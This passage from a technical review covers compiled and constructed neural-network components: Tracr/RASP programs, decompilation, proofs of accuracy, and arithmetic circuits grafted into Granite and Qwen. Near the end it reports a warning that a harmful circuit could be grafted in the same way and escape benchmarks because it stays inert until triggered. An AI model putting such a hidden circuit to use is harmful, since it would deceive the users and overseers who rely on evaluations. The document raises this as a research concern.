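Later work has mostly confirmed that compiled solutions are fragile. Saldyt and Kambhampati trained their compiled graph networks further and found that some drifted from the correct solution, depending on the random order of the training data. They cite a similar result from 2022 for a logic procedure compiled into a transformer. They had expected this because compiled weights look so unlike trained ones. A compiled network may store an important variable in a single number, with nothing to offset an error in it.

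In the puzzle games in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, a single standard PPO update removed most of a written network's success, even when its weights were meant to withstand noise. The paper leaves open whether training would do less damage in games that give frequent rewards, where reinforcement learning generally works better.

A theorem by Shaw and colleagues suggests when a compiled solution should be stable. It applies to training on a program's intermediate values with a penalty on the size of the weights. If the program is minimal for the training data, any small change to a single compiled weight increases the sum of the loss and the penalty. If the program contains a rule or condition that the data don't require, this no longer holds, and the penalty can gradually remove the extra weights. The theorem covers only changes to one weight at a time, so changing several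 together might still reduce the sum. But it suggests that training preserves the rules that the training data require. This is unfortunate for safety, because ordinary training data rarely require rules for emergencies.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that solved layers can stay unchanged while training continues. Its idealized transformer learns one layer at a time. The functions inside are flat at the values a well-trained layer produces, so the gradient for that layer's weights is extremely small. The training procedure rounds the weights to a grid after each step. The changes to finished layers are too small to reach the next grid point, so rounding cancels them. These layers were trained, but the same idea could protect constructed layers if a designer can make the functions flat at the values those layers produce.

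### How far the weights may move

For a simple unit, we can work out how much change is harmless. The conjunction used in written networks computes

ReLU(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1))

from *m* inputs that are each exactly 0 or 1. The total inside the brackets is 1 if all the inputs are 1, and otherwise at most 0. Suppose that a later component treats anything above 1/2 as "yes", and that training moves each weight and the bias by at most *d*. With all inputs at 1, the total changes by at most (m + 1)d, because *m* weights and one bias contribute. With one input at 0, it changes by at most *m* × *d*. The answer therefore stays right for every input as long as

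d < 1 / (2(m + 1))

This allows each number to move by 0.167 for two conditions, but only 0.024 for 20. The limit can't be any higher in general. If all 20 weights and the bias fall by exactly 1/42, the total when every input is 1 is 1 − 21/42 = 1/2, and the answer is no longer clear.

Training can use up such an allowance quickly. With the Adam optimizer, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate in each step if its gradient keeps the same sign, so 24 steps would be enough at a rate of 0.001. A PPO update usually takes many small steps on the same batch of experience. With common settings, it takes 320 steps at a rate of 0.0003, which could move a weight by about 0.1. This might explain how a single update could ruin a written network.

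Weight decay can break a unit that the training data never activate. If no training example meets all 20 conditions, the unit always outputs zero during training, and its gradient is zero. Some training setups decay the weights but not the biases. With the decay settings above, the sum of the 20 weights then falls from 20 to 19.5 in about 2,500 steps, while the bias stays at −19. After that, the unit no longer recognizes a case that meets every condition. If the bias shrinks too, the unit stays correct for about 69,000 steps, although the bias leaves its permitted range after only 125. The bound is therefore cautious, because it guarantees that small changes are harmless, but larger ones can be harmless too.

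Errors also grow from layer to layer. If the inputs are themselves wrong by up to *e*, the error in the unit's total can be as large as

(m + 1)d + m(1 + d)e

With 20 conditions per unit and a change of 0.001 in each weight and bias, the worst-case error is 0.021 after one layer, 0.44 after two and almost 9 after three. The two-unit correction from Yang and colleagues' construction, which turns values of 1/4 or less into 0 and values of 3/4 or more into 1, would stop this growth. It works only if the correcting units don't change at all and the error in each layer stays within 1/4, which halves the allowed change in each weight and bias to 0.012 for 20 conditions.

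### Freezing, checking again or bounding the change

The most reliable remedy is to freeze the constructed part, so that gradient descent adjusts only the rest. The certificate then remains valid as long as the arithmetic is the same and the inputs stay within the domain. For a part with an exact specification, there is nothing left to learn. But the meaning of the frozen part's inputs can still change. Lindner and colleagues froze all the compiled weights during compression, and the encoding of the sorted places still changed.

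Frozen parts can also hinder training. Saldyt and Kambhampati point out that a compiled component inside a larger network has to pass back useful gradients. A conjunction of 20 conditions outputs zero for nearly all inputs, and for those inputs the gradient it passes back is also zero. A network being trained to supply the conditions would learn nothing from those examples.

If the constructed part has to change, one can certify it again after training, but how practical this is depends on the certificate. Testing the arithmetic-logic unit on every input takes seconds, whatever the weights are. The quick check of the routing network relied on zero weights for the last 12 bits of the address. If training makes those weights nonzero, the check has to cover all 4.3 billion addresses, which would take about 26 hours at the same speed. The check for card numbers would probably become impractical,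 because it needs whole-number weights, which training would not preserve.

Random tests are no substitute, since they missed some of the faults that Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted. A higher score is not a substitute either, as the taxi's broken fuel requirement showed.

The third option is to limit the change during training. After every step, the software moves any weight outside its permitted range back to the edge of that range. A bound like the one for conjunctions then covers every network that training could produce, so nobody has to check the result afterwards. However, the part can barely learn. In a conjunction of 20 conditions, a weight of 1 could only move between 0.976 and 1.024, which is too little to drop a condition or add a new one. This option makes sense mainly for a part that needs slight tuning around a fixed procedure.

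Constructed weights are mostly small whole numbers. If a part of the network was built with only whole-number weights and training has moved each of them by less than 1/2, rounding them to the nearest whole number restores the original weights and their certificate. The result is the same as if the engineer had frozen that part, except that the rest of the network has adapted to the slightly different weights it had during training.

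## Programs and proofs recovered from trained networks

Instead of constructing a network's weights from a procedure, researchers have also trained networks first and then tried to recover programs from them or prove things about them. If this worked for large networks, there would be much less reason to construct networks to guarantee their behavior.

### Transformers that train into programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that a script can convert it into Python code after training. As in a network compiled by Tracr, every variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. An attention head reads one variable each for its query, key and value. A table assigns one matching key to each possible query, and the head copies the value from the nearest match. Other heads count matches instead. Each MLP reads two variables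 and works as a lookup table. Only the last layer, which adds up the evidence for each possible answer, has ordinary real-valued weights.

In one small task, the input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The network must give the number that followed this letter earlier, so the answer for "b3c4a3c" is 4. The trained network has two heads:

| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
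|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied by the first head | – | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The first head copies each token to the next position. At the final c, the second head attends to a position that holds a copied c and returns that position's own token, 4.

Gradient descent can't switch a head abruptly from one variable to another, so during training the network uses a mixture of all the options. Each option has a score, and a softmax of the scores divided by a "temperature" sets its share of the mixture. If two options score 2 and 1, the first gets 58 percent at a temperature of 3 and almost 100 percent at 0.01. Training gradually lowers the temperature, and at the end the script keeps only the highest-scoring option for each choice.

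Friedman and colleagues tried this on short inputs, with at most 16 symbols for brackets and 8 for the other tasks. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated the experiments and also counted how often the complete answer was right. Their figures are for the best of 240 networks per task:

| Task | Symbols right, Friedman and colleagues | Symbols right, Lee and colleagues | Complete answers right, Lee and colleagues |
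|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check two kinds of brackets | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | – | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Correct programs exist for tasks on which training failed, so Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to optimization. Part of the problem is converting mixtures of choices into single choices. One network for addition got 90.5 percent of complete answers right while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2 percent right.

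The method also works on some real data. A program that finds names of people, places and organizations in news articles scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed names and false alarms. An ordinary transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2.

Having the code can make a fault easy to find. The best counting program was right on every test input, but a solver found that it returns 6 for a sequence of seven 4s. The code showed that the program counts to seven correctly but has no label for 7, because no training example had needed one. Another network with the same layout was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, always when a symbol occurred six or seven times. Lee and colleagues added such cases to the training data and trained five new networks, all of which were right on every possible input.

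A trained network can also be certified. The certificate covers the network itself because the code is translated mechanically from it. But the domain is tiny, and training doesn't reliably produce a network that can be certified. For sorting, only one of five networks was correct on every input.

Readable code can also be hard to understand. The programs for ranking symbols have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues traced one wrong answer to a correct count that the last layer weighted badly, but they couldn't work out the whole algorithm. Even a sorting program with about 300 lines is a collection of rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads looks for a 1 at early positions and a 4 at later ones.

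### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Transformer Programs* need a special architecture. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* instead translates small, ordinary GPT-2-style transformers, with one to four layers, into D-RASP. In this version of RASP, attention is a weighted average, as it is in a real transformer.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a program. Every path that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable. The input has two variables, the token and the position. A first layer with four heads adds eight more, because each head averages both input variables separately, and the MLP adds one, for a total of eleven. Each head in the second layer can compare any of the eleven with any other or with itself, which gives 121 combinations. The program for one four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines.

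This translation is provably exact if a linear function can replace layer normalization. For most trained networks the replacement is only approximate, so the researchers fit the linear function by training.

The second step shortens the program. The researchers train a gate on each component, penalizing every component that stays while trying to keep the output close to the original network's. The software then replaces the remaining tables of weights with simple operations such as "key equals query" where this does little harm. The researchers accept a program if it gives the same answer as the network on at least 90 percent of sampled inputs.

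The program with 16 million lines finds the most frequent letter in a string, and it shrank to three:

shares = average of all tokens so far
scores = shares, leaving out special tokens
prediction = softmax(scores)

For the string "obro", with a special token at each end, the letter o has a share of 1/3 and the other letters have 1/6 each, so the program answers o. The core of a sorting program is similar. At each step, it attends to the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote, so for the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes 9 after 4.

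Whether a trained network can be decompiled into a program depends largely on how it behaves on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, some networks did well on the longer inputs, and these could be turned into short programs. On three other tasks, no network did well on the longer inputs, and decompilation failed. For formal languages, such as sets of nested brackets, decompilation succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that did well on the longer inputs and for none of the three that did not.

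These results are good evidence that some trained transformers contain simple algorithms, but they are much weaker as a guarantee of how the networks behave. The exact translation is too long to read, and the short program is known to agree with the network only on most of a sample of inputs. Even if someone proved the three-line program correct, the network could still be wrong on some inputs.

### Test cases with known answers

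A decompiler or any other interpretability tool may return a plausible but wrong explanation, and for a trained network there is usually no correct one to compare it with. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to compile known programs into networks, so that researchers can check a tool's explanation against the original program.

Many of these tools look for a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behavior. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, provides transformers whose circuits are known. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), Tracr first compiles a RASP program into a transformer. A second transformer then learns to carry out the same computation in the same components, which gives it weights more like those of a normally trained network. This training doesn't always succeed. When Tan and colleagues tried to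 add 30 more programs, only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check.

They used the collection to test a tool that scores every connection in a transformer on whether it belongs to the circuit. On 16 networks the tool hadn't seen, the median result was 0.946, meaning that a connection inside the circuit scored higher than one outside it about 95 percent of the time. They limit their conclusions to networks of this kind.

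Several projects have also used compiled networks to train a second network that translates Tracr's weights back into RASP. One of these decompilers, trained on about 550,000 random programs, produced an equivalent program for 73 percent of new networks. It was about a thousand times larger than the networks it could translate.

A tool that fails on these networks probably won't work on harder ones, so the tests are useful for ruling tools out. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a tool will work on harder networks, because the tool may depend on the tidy layout of Tracr's weights, which even compression disturbed. InterpBench's networks have more natural weights, but they were still trained to follow short programs that people chose. A language model may contain no such program for many of the things it does.

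### Proving a minimum accuracy

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

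The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 47, 47, 47, the 50 gets about 93 percent of the attention, but if the input is 50, 49, 49, 49, it gets only 53 percent.

A proof can use this structure to avoid running the network on every input. Take the input 7, 12, 50, 30. The last number matters separately because the network gives its answer at that position. The output for a mixture of other numbers is roughly an average of the outputs for each of them alone. So if the network is right whenever the numbers besides 50 and 30 are all 7s or all 12s, in any order, it is also right for the mixture. The full argument includes a few more cases, such as a second 30 or 50. Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is therefore enough.

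Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations. For example, they treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to, then allow for the largest error this could cause.

| Proof | Calculations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |
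| The same, with errors added less carefully | 2 million | 34.9% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from adding worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network contributes 0 if the largest number is 20 and 10 if it is 40, while another contributes 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

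The guarantee applies to the trained network itself, and nobody had to choose its weights. But it covers only average accuracy, which is weaker than a guarantee that every answer is correct. With a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent, the network could still give almost 800,000 wrong answers, and the proof doesn't show which ones.

The method also depends on how well someone understands the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Whatever the explanation leaves out looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that the noise adds up in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights separately, the largest possible error grew to many times the actual error, and the bound became useless.

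Larger networks make this worse. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to MLPs in small networks that do modular addition, but researchers still had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the proofs. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all layers of the first as a combination of a few features. The possible error after each layer is

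K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error in this layer)

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 10, an error of 0.001 could grow to 1,000 in six layers. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

### Circuits that provably agree with the network

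A more modest aim is to prove that a simplified version of a network behaves like the original near certain inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits in image classifiers. They form a circuit by keeping some of the network's units or filters and setting the rest to zero. They join the circuit and the complete network into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a fixed amount under any small change to a given set of images.

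The search starts with the complete network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds. The usual method only compares outputs on sample images, and its circuits often fail when the images change slightly:

| Images | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Proved circuits that do | Average time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 50 minutes |
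| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, with an average of 19 filters instead of 16 for photographs. They aren't always as small as possible, because two components may cancel each other out, so that removing either one changes the output but removing both doesn't. Hadad and colleagues give conditions under which the search can't get stuck in this way.

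This guarantee covers only whether the circuit agrees with the network, so both can be wrong. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit will make the same mistake. The proof is still useful to anyone who wants to study the smaller circuit in place of the network. So far, such proofs work only for small image classifiers.

### What has been possible in language models

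For language models, researchers have proved agreement between the original and its imitation only for single layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study networks trained to imitate a layer using features with readable labels. They prove a limit on how far the imitation can differ from the layer for all inputs between a sentence and its variants with synonyms. In GPT-2, this limit gets worse in later layers. The differences found by deliberate attacks grow as well, so the worsening isn't just a weakness of the proof.

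Retraining one imitation to make it easier to verify reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest for every variant. This may be partly due to the language model, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21 percent of cases.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) check a published claim that two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, detect repeated names. They could prove that one head keeps its main target under very small changes to the input vectors on all 60 test prompts, but could prove this for the other head on only one prompt. The changes are much smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, so even the successful proofs cover no text other than the test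 prompts themselves.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) first looked for a provable circuit in a trained model of about the same size, using the task of choosing the closing bracket that matches an opening one. Small circuits were nearly always right, but the only circuit that was always right used all 144 attention heads. For a similar task with quotation marks, Somani removed the model's layer normalization, replaced its attention heads with short programs that determine where to attend, and trained only the weights that pass on the programs' results. A circuit with three connections then provably chose the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in its domain.

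Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". This conclusion may be too general, because the two tasks use different symbols and the evidence comes from one model. But it fits the other results, in which proofs about unmodified language models cover single layers or heads. Even Somani's proof assumes exact arithmetic and covers the circuit with all other connections set to zero, so it doesn't guarantee which quotation mark the complete model would write.

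## Constructed circuits inside trained models

Proofs about unmodified language models cover only single layers or heads, while a circuit constructed for arithmetic can be exact. Several projects therefore put such circuits into trained models, where the trained part handles text or data and the circuit applies the rule. The projects differ in how much training they need to connect the two parts. A circuit's certificate remains valid only if this training leaves the circuit's weights unchanged.

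### Training a language model to imitate a program

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, use the most training. They compiled three RASP programs with Tracr, then trained GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model, to reproduce what the compiled networks compute. The training minimizes the sum of the task error, the change in the model's predictions on ordinary text, and the mismatch between the two networks' residual streams. To measure the mismatch, they use a linear map to translate the language model's vectors into the compiled network's variables at each layer. During training, they also swap the part of each vector that the map doesn't read with the same part of another example's vector, which forces the model to rely on the program's variables.

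| Task | Test inputs | Trained to imitate the program | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | like the training data | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Addition | 4-digit sums | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting x's | like the training data | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting x's | three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Brackets (Shuffle-Dyck) | like the training data | 99.9% | 100% |
| Brackets (Shuffle-Dyck) | three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |

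The program helped with brackets, but for addition and counting the model evidently learned something that works only near its training data. The model is not exact on any of the three tasks, so a certificate for the compiled program does not guarantee the behavior of the language model that imitates it. The method is more useful for interpretability, because the program's variables can be read from the residual stream, and adding noise to them harms accuracy much more than adding noise in random directions.

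### Frozen modules in scientific models

Sheneman, whose compiler has a proof of correctness, freezes the compiled modules and trains only the parts around them. In the simplest case, a scientist knows an equation but not its constants. Gradients pass through the frozen equation, so gradient descent can adjust the constants to fit the data.

This recovered the constants in 13 of 15 physics formulas to within 1 percent from noisy data. For the other two, the equation was right but training got stuck, and one of the errors exceeded 95 percent. Ordinary networks with about 12,700 weights fitted the training range reasonably well, but most made very large errors on inputs up to five times larger. Writing the equations by hand in PyTorch gave the same results as compiling them, so the advantage comes from knowing the equation, not from the compiler.

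It gets harder when a trained network has to supply part of the equation. The acceleration of a damped pendulum is

−(g/L) sin θ + damping

where θ is the angle. With both terms compiled, training found g/L to within 0.08 percent. When a trained network supplied the damping, training arrived at 5.16 for g/L instead of 9.81. The network receives the angle too, so it can imitate part of gravity, and the data determine only the sum of the two terms. The hybrid's predictions were still much better than those of a purely trained network, with about one eighteenth of the mean squared error. But its frozen module was computing gravity exactly with the wrong constant.

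In a similar experiment on heat flow, a trained network supplied an unknown heat source, and the compiled part's constant came out as 0.0096 instead of 0.01. The source depended only on position, not temperature, which presumably made it harder for the trained network to imitate the compiled term.

Saldyt and Kambhampati proposed libraries of compiled routines for language models in *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024). Training a model to use such routines raises a problem they point out in later work: a compiled component has to pass back useful gradients.

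### Switching between a language model and a compiled module

*Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) runs compiled modules next to a pretrained language model and chooses between them at every token. The language model gives each possible next token a score between 0 and 1. The module gives one token a score of 1 and the others 0, and a gate multiplies the module's scores by 0 or 1. The system writes the token with the highest score, so it writes the module's token whenever the gate is 1. For 364425 − 216582, for example, a language model alone might write 148843, but with the subtraction module the system writes the correct answer, 147843.

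*A CPU Inside an LLM* describes this as fusion through trained adapters, but the gate Weng and colleagues describe is a fixed switch. Vergara-Browne and Soto point out that handwritten rules determine when it switches, and they question what the system gains over running external code. One answer is that the system also works for small language models that can't write code.

The evidence that some of the modules are correct is also weaker than the word "compiled" suggests. A language model wrote 20 candidate programs for a task, Tracr compiled them, and the software kept those that gave the right answers on a few examples. The printed example for parity mistakenly treats RASP's averaging operation as a count, so it gives 1 for the input 1, 0, where the average is 1/2.

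### Grafting a calculator into a language model

*A CPU Inside an LLM* puts an arithmetic circuit into a language model's own layers without gradient descent. The circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies integers of up to six digits, but the two factors in a multiplication can have at most seven digits combined. It has 1.33 million nonzero weights in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and 2.39 million in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B.

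The circuit first needs space in the residual stream. These models already use all 2,560 dimensions, and clearing some of them in Granite raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14 to 1,743. The graft therefore adds new dimensions, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and sets all weights between old and new dimensions to zero.

The added dimensions still disturb the language model, because of normalization. Before each block, these models divide the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. The vector (6, 8) has a root mean square of 7.07 and becomes (0.85, 1.13). With two empty dimensions added, (6, 8, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 5, and the first two entries become 1.2 and 1.6. Multiplying them by √(2/4) restores the old values. For Granite the factor is √(2560/3700), or about 0.83, which the graft builds into the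 normalization weights. Without this correction, Granite's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.7 to 57.5 percent.

### Cancelling an unknown scale

Normalization also rescales the circuit's numbers. A stored 7 arrives at the next block as 7λ, where the scale λ depends on everything else in the vector and can vary by a factor of more than 250. The circuit therefore also stores a constant 1, which arrives as λ, so dividing 7λ by λ recovers the 7.

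The difficulty is that these networks have no operation for division. Each unit in their MLP blocks multiplies two sums, after passing one of them through the function SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and there are no biases. Suppose that the constant arrives as *r* and the value as *v*. A unit with the factor *a* can compute

SiLU(−ar) × (−av) = (v/r) × t²/(1 + eᵗ), where t = ar

This is the ratio we want, v/r, times a number that still depends on the scale through *t*. The solution is to add up a row of units with increasing factors. If the factors double from one unit to the next, the unwanted numbers are:

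| Factor *a* | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.269 | 0.477 | 0.288 | 0.021 |
| r = 2 | 0.027 | 0.094 | 0.269 | 0.477 | 0.288 | 0.021 | 0.000 |

Doubling the scale only moves the numbers one place along the row. If the row is long enough, they still add up to about 1.187, so multiplying the total by 0.843 gives v/r at any scale. The graft uses factors that are each 1.73 times the previous one, which in exact arithmetic keeps the error from the spacing below seven millionths of the result. Replacing the row with a single factor lowered Granite's arithmetic accuracy from 96.7 to 8.3 percent.

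### Moving digits and carrying

The circuit next brings the digits of both numbers to the equals sign. Granite's attention heads rotate queries and keys according to position, so the score for two tokens is a weighted sum of cosines that depends on the distance between them. The graft uses weights, some of them negative, that give a number at the desired distance a score of 1 and a number at any other distance up to 1,024 a score of at most −0.355. Tokens that aren't part of a calculation have a key of zero and therefore score 0. If there is no number at the desired distance, these tokens score highest, and the head fetches nothing. The circuit copies each number together with its constant 1, so the same division as before removes the scale the number had at its old position.

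In Qwen, three quarters of the layers have no attention. They carry a running summary of the text forward, and each can also read the last few tokens directly. The graft clears its share of the summary at each step and uses the direct reads to shift values by one to three tokens. Several such layers in a row can reach nine tokens back. These layers apply SiLU to every value that passes through them, so the graft sends each value through twice, once negated. Subtracting the results recovers the value exactly, because SiLU(u) − SiLU(−u) = u.

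Multiplication then works as it does on paper. For 348 × 29, the products in each column add up to 72, 52, 35 and 6, from right to left:

| Column | Products | With carry | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 72 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
| tens | 52 | 59 | 9 | 5 |
| hundreds | 35 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| thousands | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the result is 10,092. The circuit finds a carry by checking which thresholds (9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on) the total exceeds.

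The circuit writes the answer by adding a large bonus to the score of each correct token in turn. After the last digit, it adds zero, and the language model continues the sentence by itself.

### Arithmetic and language after the graft

The paper tested 1,200 new calculations in bfloat16:

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
| Circuit's own output correct | 99.17% | 100% |
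| First whole number in the reply correct | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| First number correct, with no decimals added | 90.75% | 99.50% |

The 99.17 and 100 percent figures therefore count only the digits that the circuit produced. The lower rows are a better measure of the whole reply, which is what a user sees.

The paper compares the graft with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model and trains a small set of added weights, on the same models. After 400 steps of LoRA training on 12,800 examples, Granite got 42.2 percent of a comparison set right and Qwen 61.7 percent, against 96.7 and 99.7 percent with the graft. However, LoRA training lowered Qwen's score from 73.7 percent, which suggests the baseline was badly tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve. A program that recognizes calculations and passes them to Python got 100 percent, so the graft is mainly of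 interest where a system can't call outside code.

The graft appears to have very little effect on language ability. Five benchmarks, with 4,392 questions in total, and the largest acceptable losses were fixed before the tests were run. Overall accuracy went from 56.5 to 56.9 percent for Granite and from 66.1 to 66.4 percent for Qwen, and all 14 comparisons stayed within their limits. The graft did change what the models wrote. When the original and grafted versions of each model continued 80 prompts by 48 tokens, only half of the continuations were identical for Granite and 78 percent for Qwen. A theorem limits how much the graft can disturb a single normalization step, but there is no comparable limit on how much the model's text can change.

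Most of the added table entries are zeros. Storing them in the usual way nearly doubles Granite's size, from 3.7 to 7.2 billion weights. Running the circuit separately alongside the model avoids this and increases memory use only from 6.8 to 7.9 GiB.

The same building blocks also produced a circuit that evaluates logical formulas such as "True AND NOT False OR True". It was right on all 576 formulas in its domain in each of three prompt formats. This comes closer to a certificate than the arithmetic tests do, since addition alone has about four trillion possible pairs of numbers. But the formulas could also appear in many other contexts that were not tested.

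### A processor and a story writer inside a host

A processor grafted into a model can run any program that fits in its memory, whereas a grafted calculator can perform only three operations. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two such processor projects. Qwenputer compiled a 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, and QwenPU added a unit that calculates with vectors. QwenPU can run a small trained language model, stories260K, as an ordinary C program. This is extremely slow, because the host model has to produce about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story that stories260K writes.

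Chawla and Dhiman avoid the processor by compiling a small trained network directly into the host, so that each character takes one token. The obstacle is bfloat16, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. An ordinary trained network has fractional weights and sums of any size, so they restricted their story writer during training to make every hidden unit output 1 if a whole-number total *z* reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. This is the same step function as in written networks, ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ). When the threshold is high, z − θ + 1 stays small, and when it is low, the compiler uses a mirrored version that counts down from the threshold. If the largest and smallest possible totals differ by at most 511, one of the two versions never involves a number above 256. The first layer adds 24 table entries between −7 and 7, so its totals differ by at most 336.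 In the next two layers, each unit has at most 500 inputs of 0 or 1, with weights of 1 or −1, so the totals differ by at most 500.

The trained network also runs exactly, but its only specification is its own whole-number version after training. The host is guaranteed to reproduce the story writer, but this guarantee does not cover the stories themselves, which become inconsistent about their characters within a few sentences. The restrictions probably contribute to this. The network gives the correct next character of text a geometric mean probability of about 45 percent, compared with 54 percent for stories260K.

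The evidence for exact reproduction is the argument about number ranges, together with test runs of 300 characters that matched the whole-number version. Chawla and Dhiman say that these runs don't verify every possible sequence. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB, although the host has only 0.8 billion weights. They don't claim that it is faster or uses fewer computing resources than running the story writer as a separate program.

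### One request through the interface

Suppose that a grafted Granite is working on a word problem and has just written "348 * 29 =". The right answer now depends on several steps, and only some of them carry a proof:

| Step | Proved | Only tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a calculation | the circuit adds nothing when its gates are off | that the gates are off for other text |
| Read the numbers | an error limit for fetching, in exact arithmetic | reading complete numbers from real text |
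| Compute | carries in float32 | carries in bfloat16, complete results |
| Return control | – | that the model doesn't extend the number |
| Use the answer | – | benchmark scores |

These proofs are ordinary mathematical arguments that no computer has checked, and no theorem covers every step from the text to the answer. They also assume that the model has written down the right calculation.

The circuit recognizes a calculation by detecting two whole numbers, an operator and an equals sign, while guards exclude similar patterns. A guard blocks the circuit by pushing its gates so far below zero that the output rounds to exactly zero in float32 and bfloat16. This is proved for the common ways of computing SiLU, but fast-math settings can break it. The evidence that the guards block everything they should comes only from tests. There were no false triggers in 11,134 cases, made up of 5,000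 passages of real text, 5,534 near misses such as "12.5 + 3.4 =" and 600 tests of the circuit for logical formulas. For the calculator, fewer than one in about 3,500 similar inputs would cause a false trigger, with 95 percent confidence. The near misses include only patterns that somebody thought of. An earlier version of the circuit responded to all 50 prompts with a dollar sign before the first number, which a guard now excludes.

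*A CPU Inside an LLM* warns that someone could graft in a harmful circuit in the same way, and that ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it, because the circuit has exactly zero effect on the model's output while inactive.

Other hybrids leave the recognition partly or wholly to the trained model. Chawla and Dhiman's system prompts the host to classify whether a message requests a story, and compares its scores for "yes" and "no". The smaller host classified 56 of 60 messages correctly. It recognized every story request, but also sent four other messages to the story writer: requests for a haiku and a limerick, a question about the history of the Eiffel Tower, and a question about a story the user had read. Kim's language model has frozen tables of text statistics that a program filled in, and an extra layer that stores new facts as separate records. A record takes effect only if its subject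 appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the model's internal vector is close enough to a stored one. After 10,000 new facts were added, the model answered 99.9 percent of the questions about them correctly, but 1.8 percent of its answers to unrelated questions changed.

Reading numbers is complicated in Granite because one token can hold up to three digits. Numbers of up to six digits can be split into tokens in 51 ways, and the circuit has to handle all of them. The proof bounds the error when a head fetches a value from another token, provided that the scales stay within an assumed range. The scales can leave this range at the very start of a text, because the first token's vector is often far larger than the others. When a calculation such as "999+1=" began the text, Granite got only 23 of 32 right, even in float32. For "99939-3=", the circuit failed to recognize the number and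 produced no output, and the language model wrote "3=3=3=3=".

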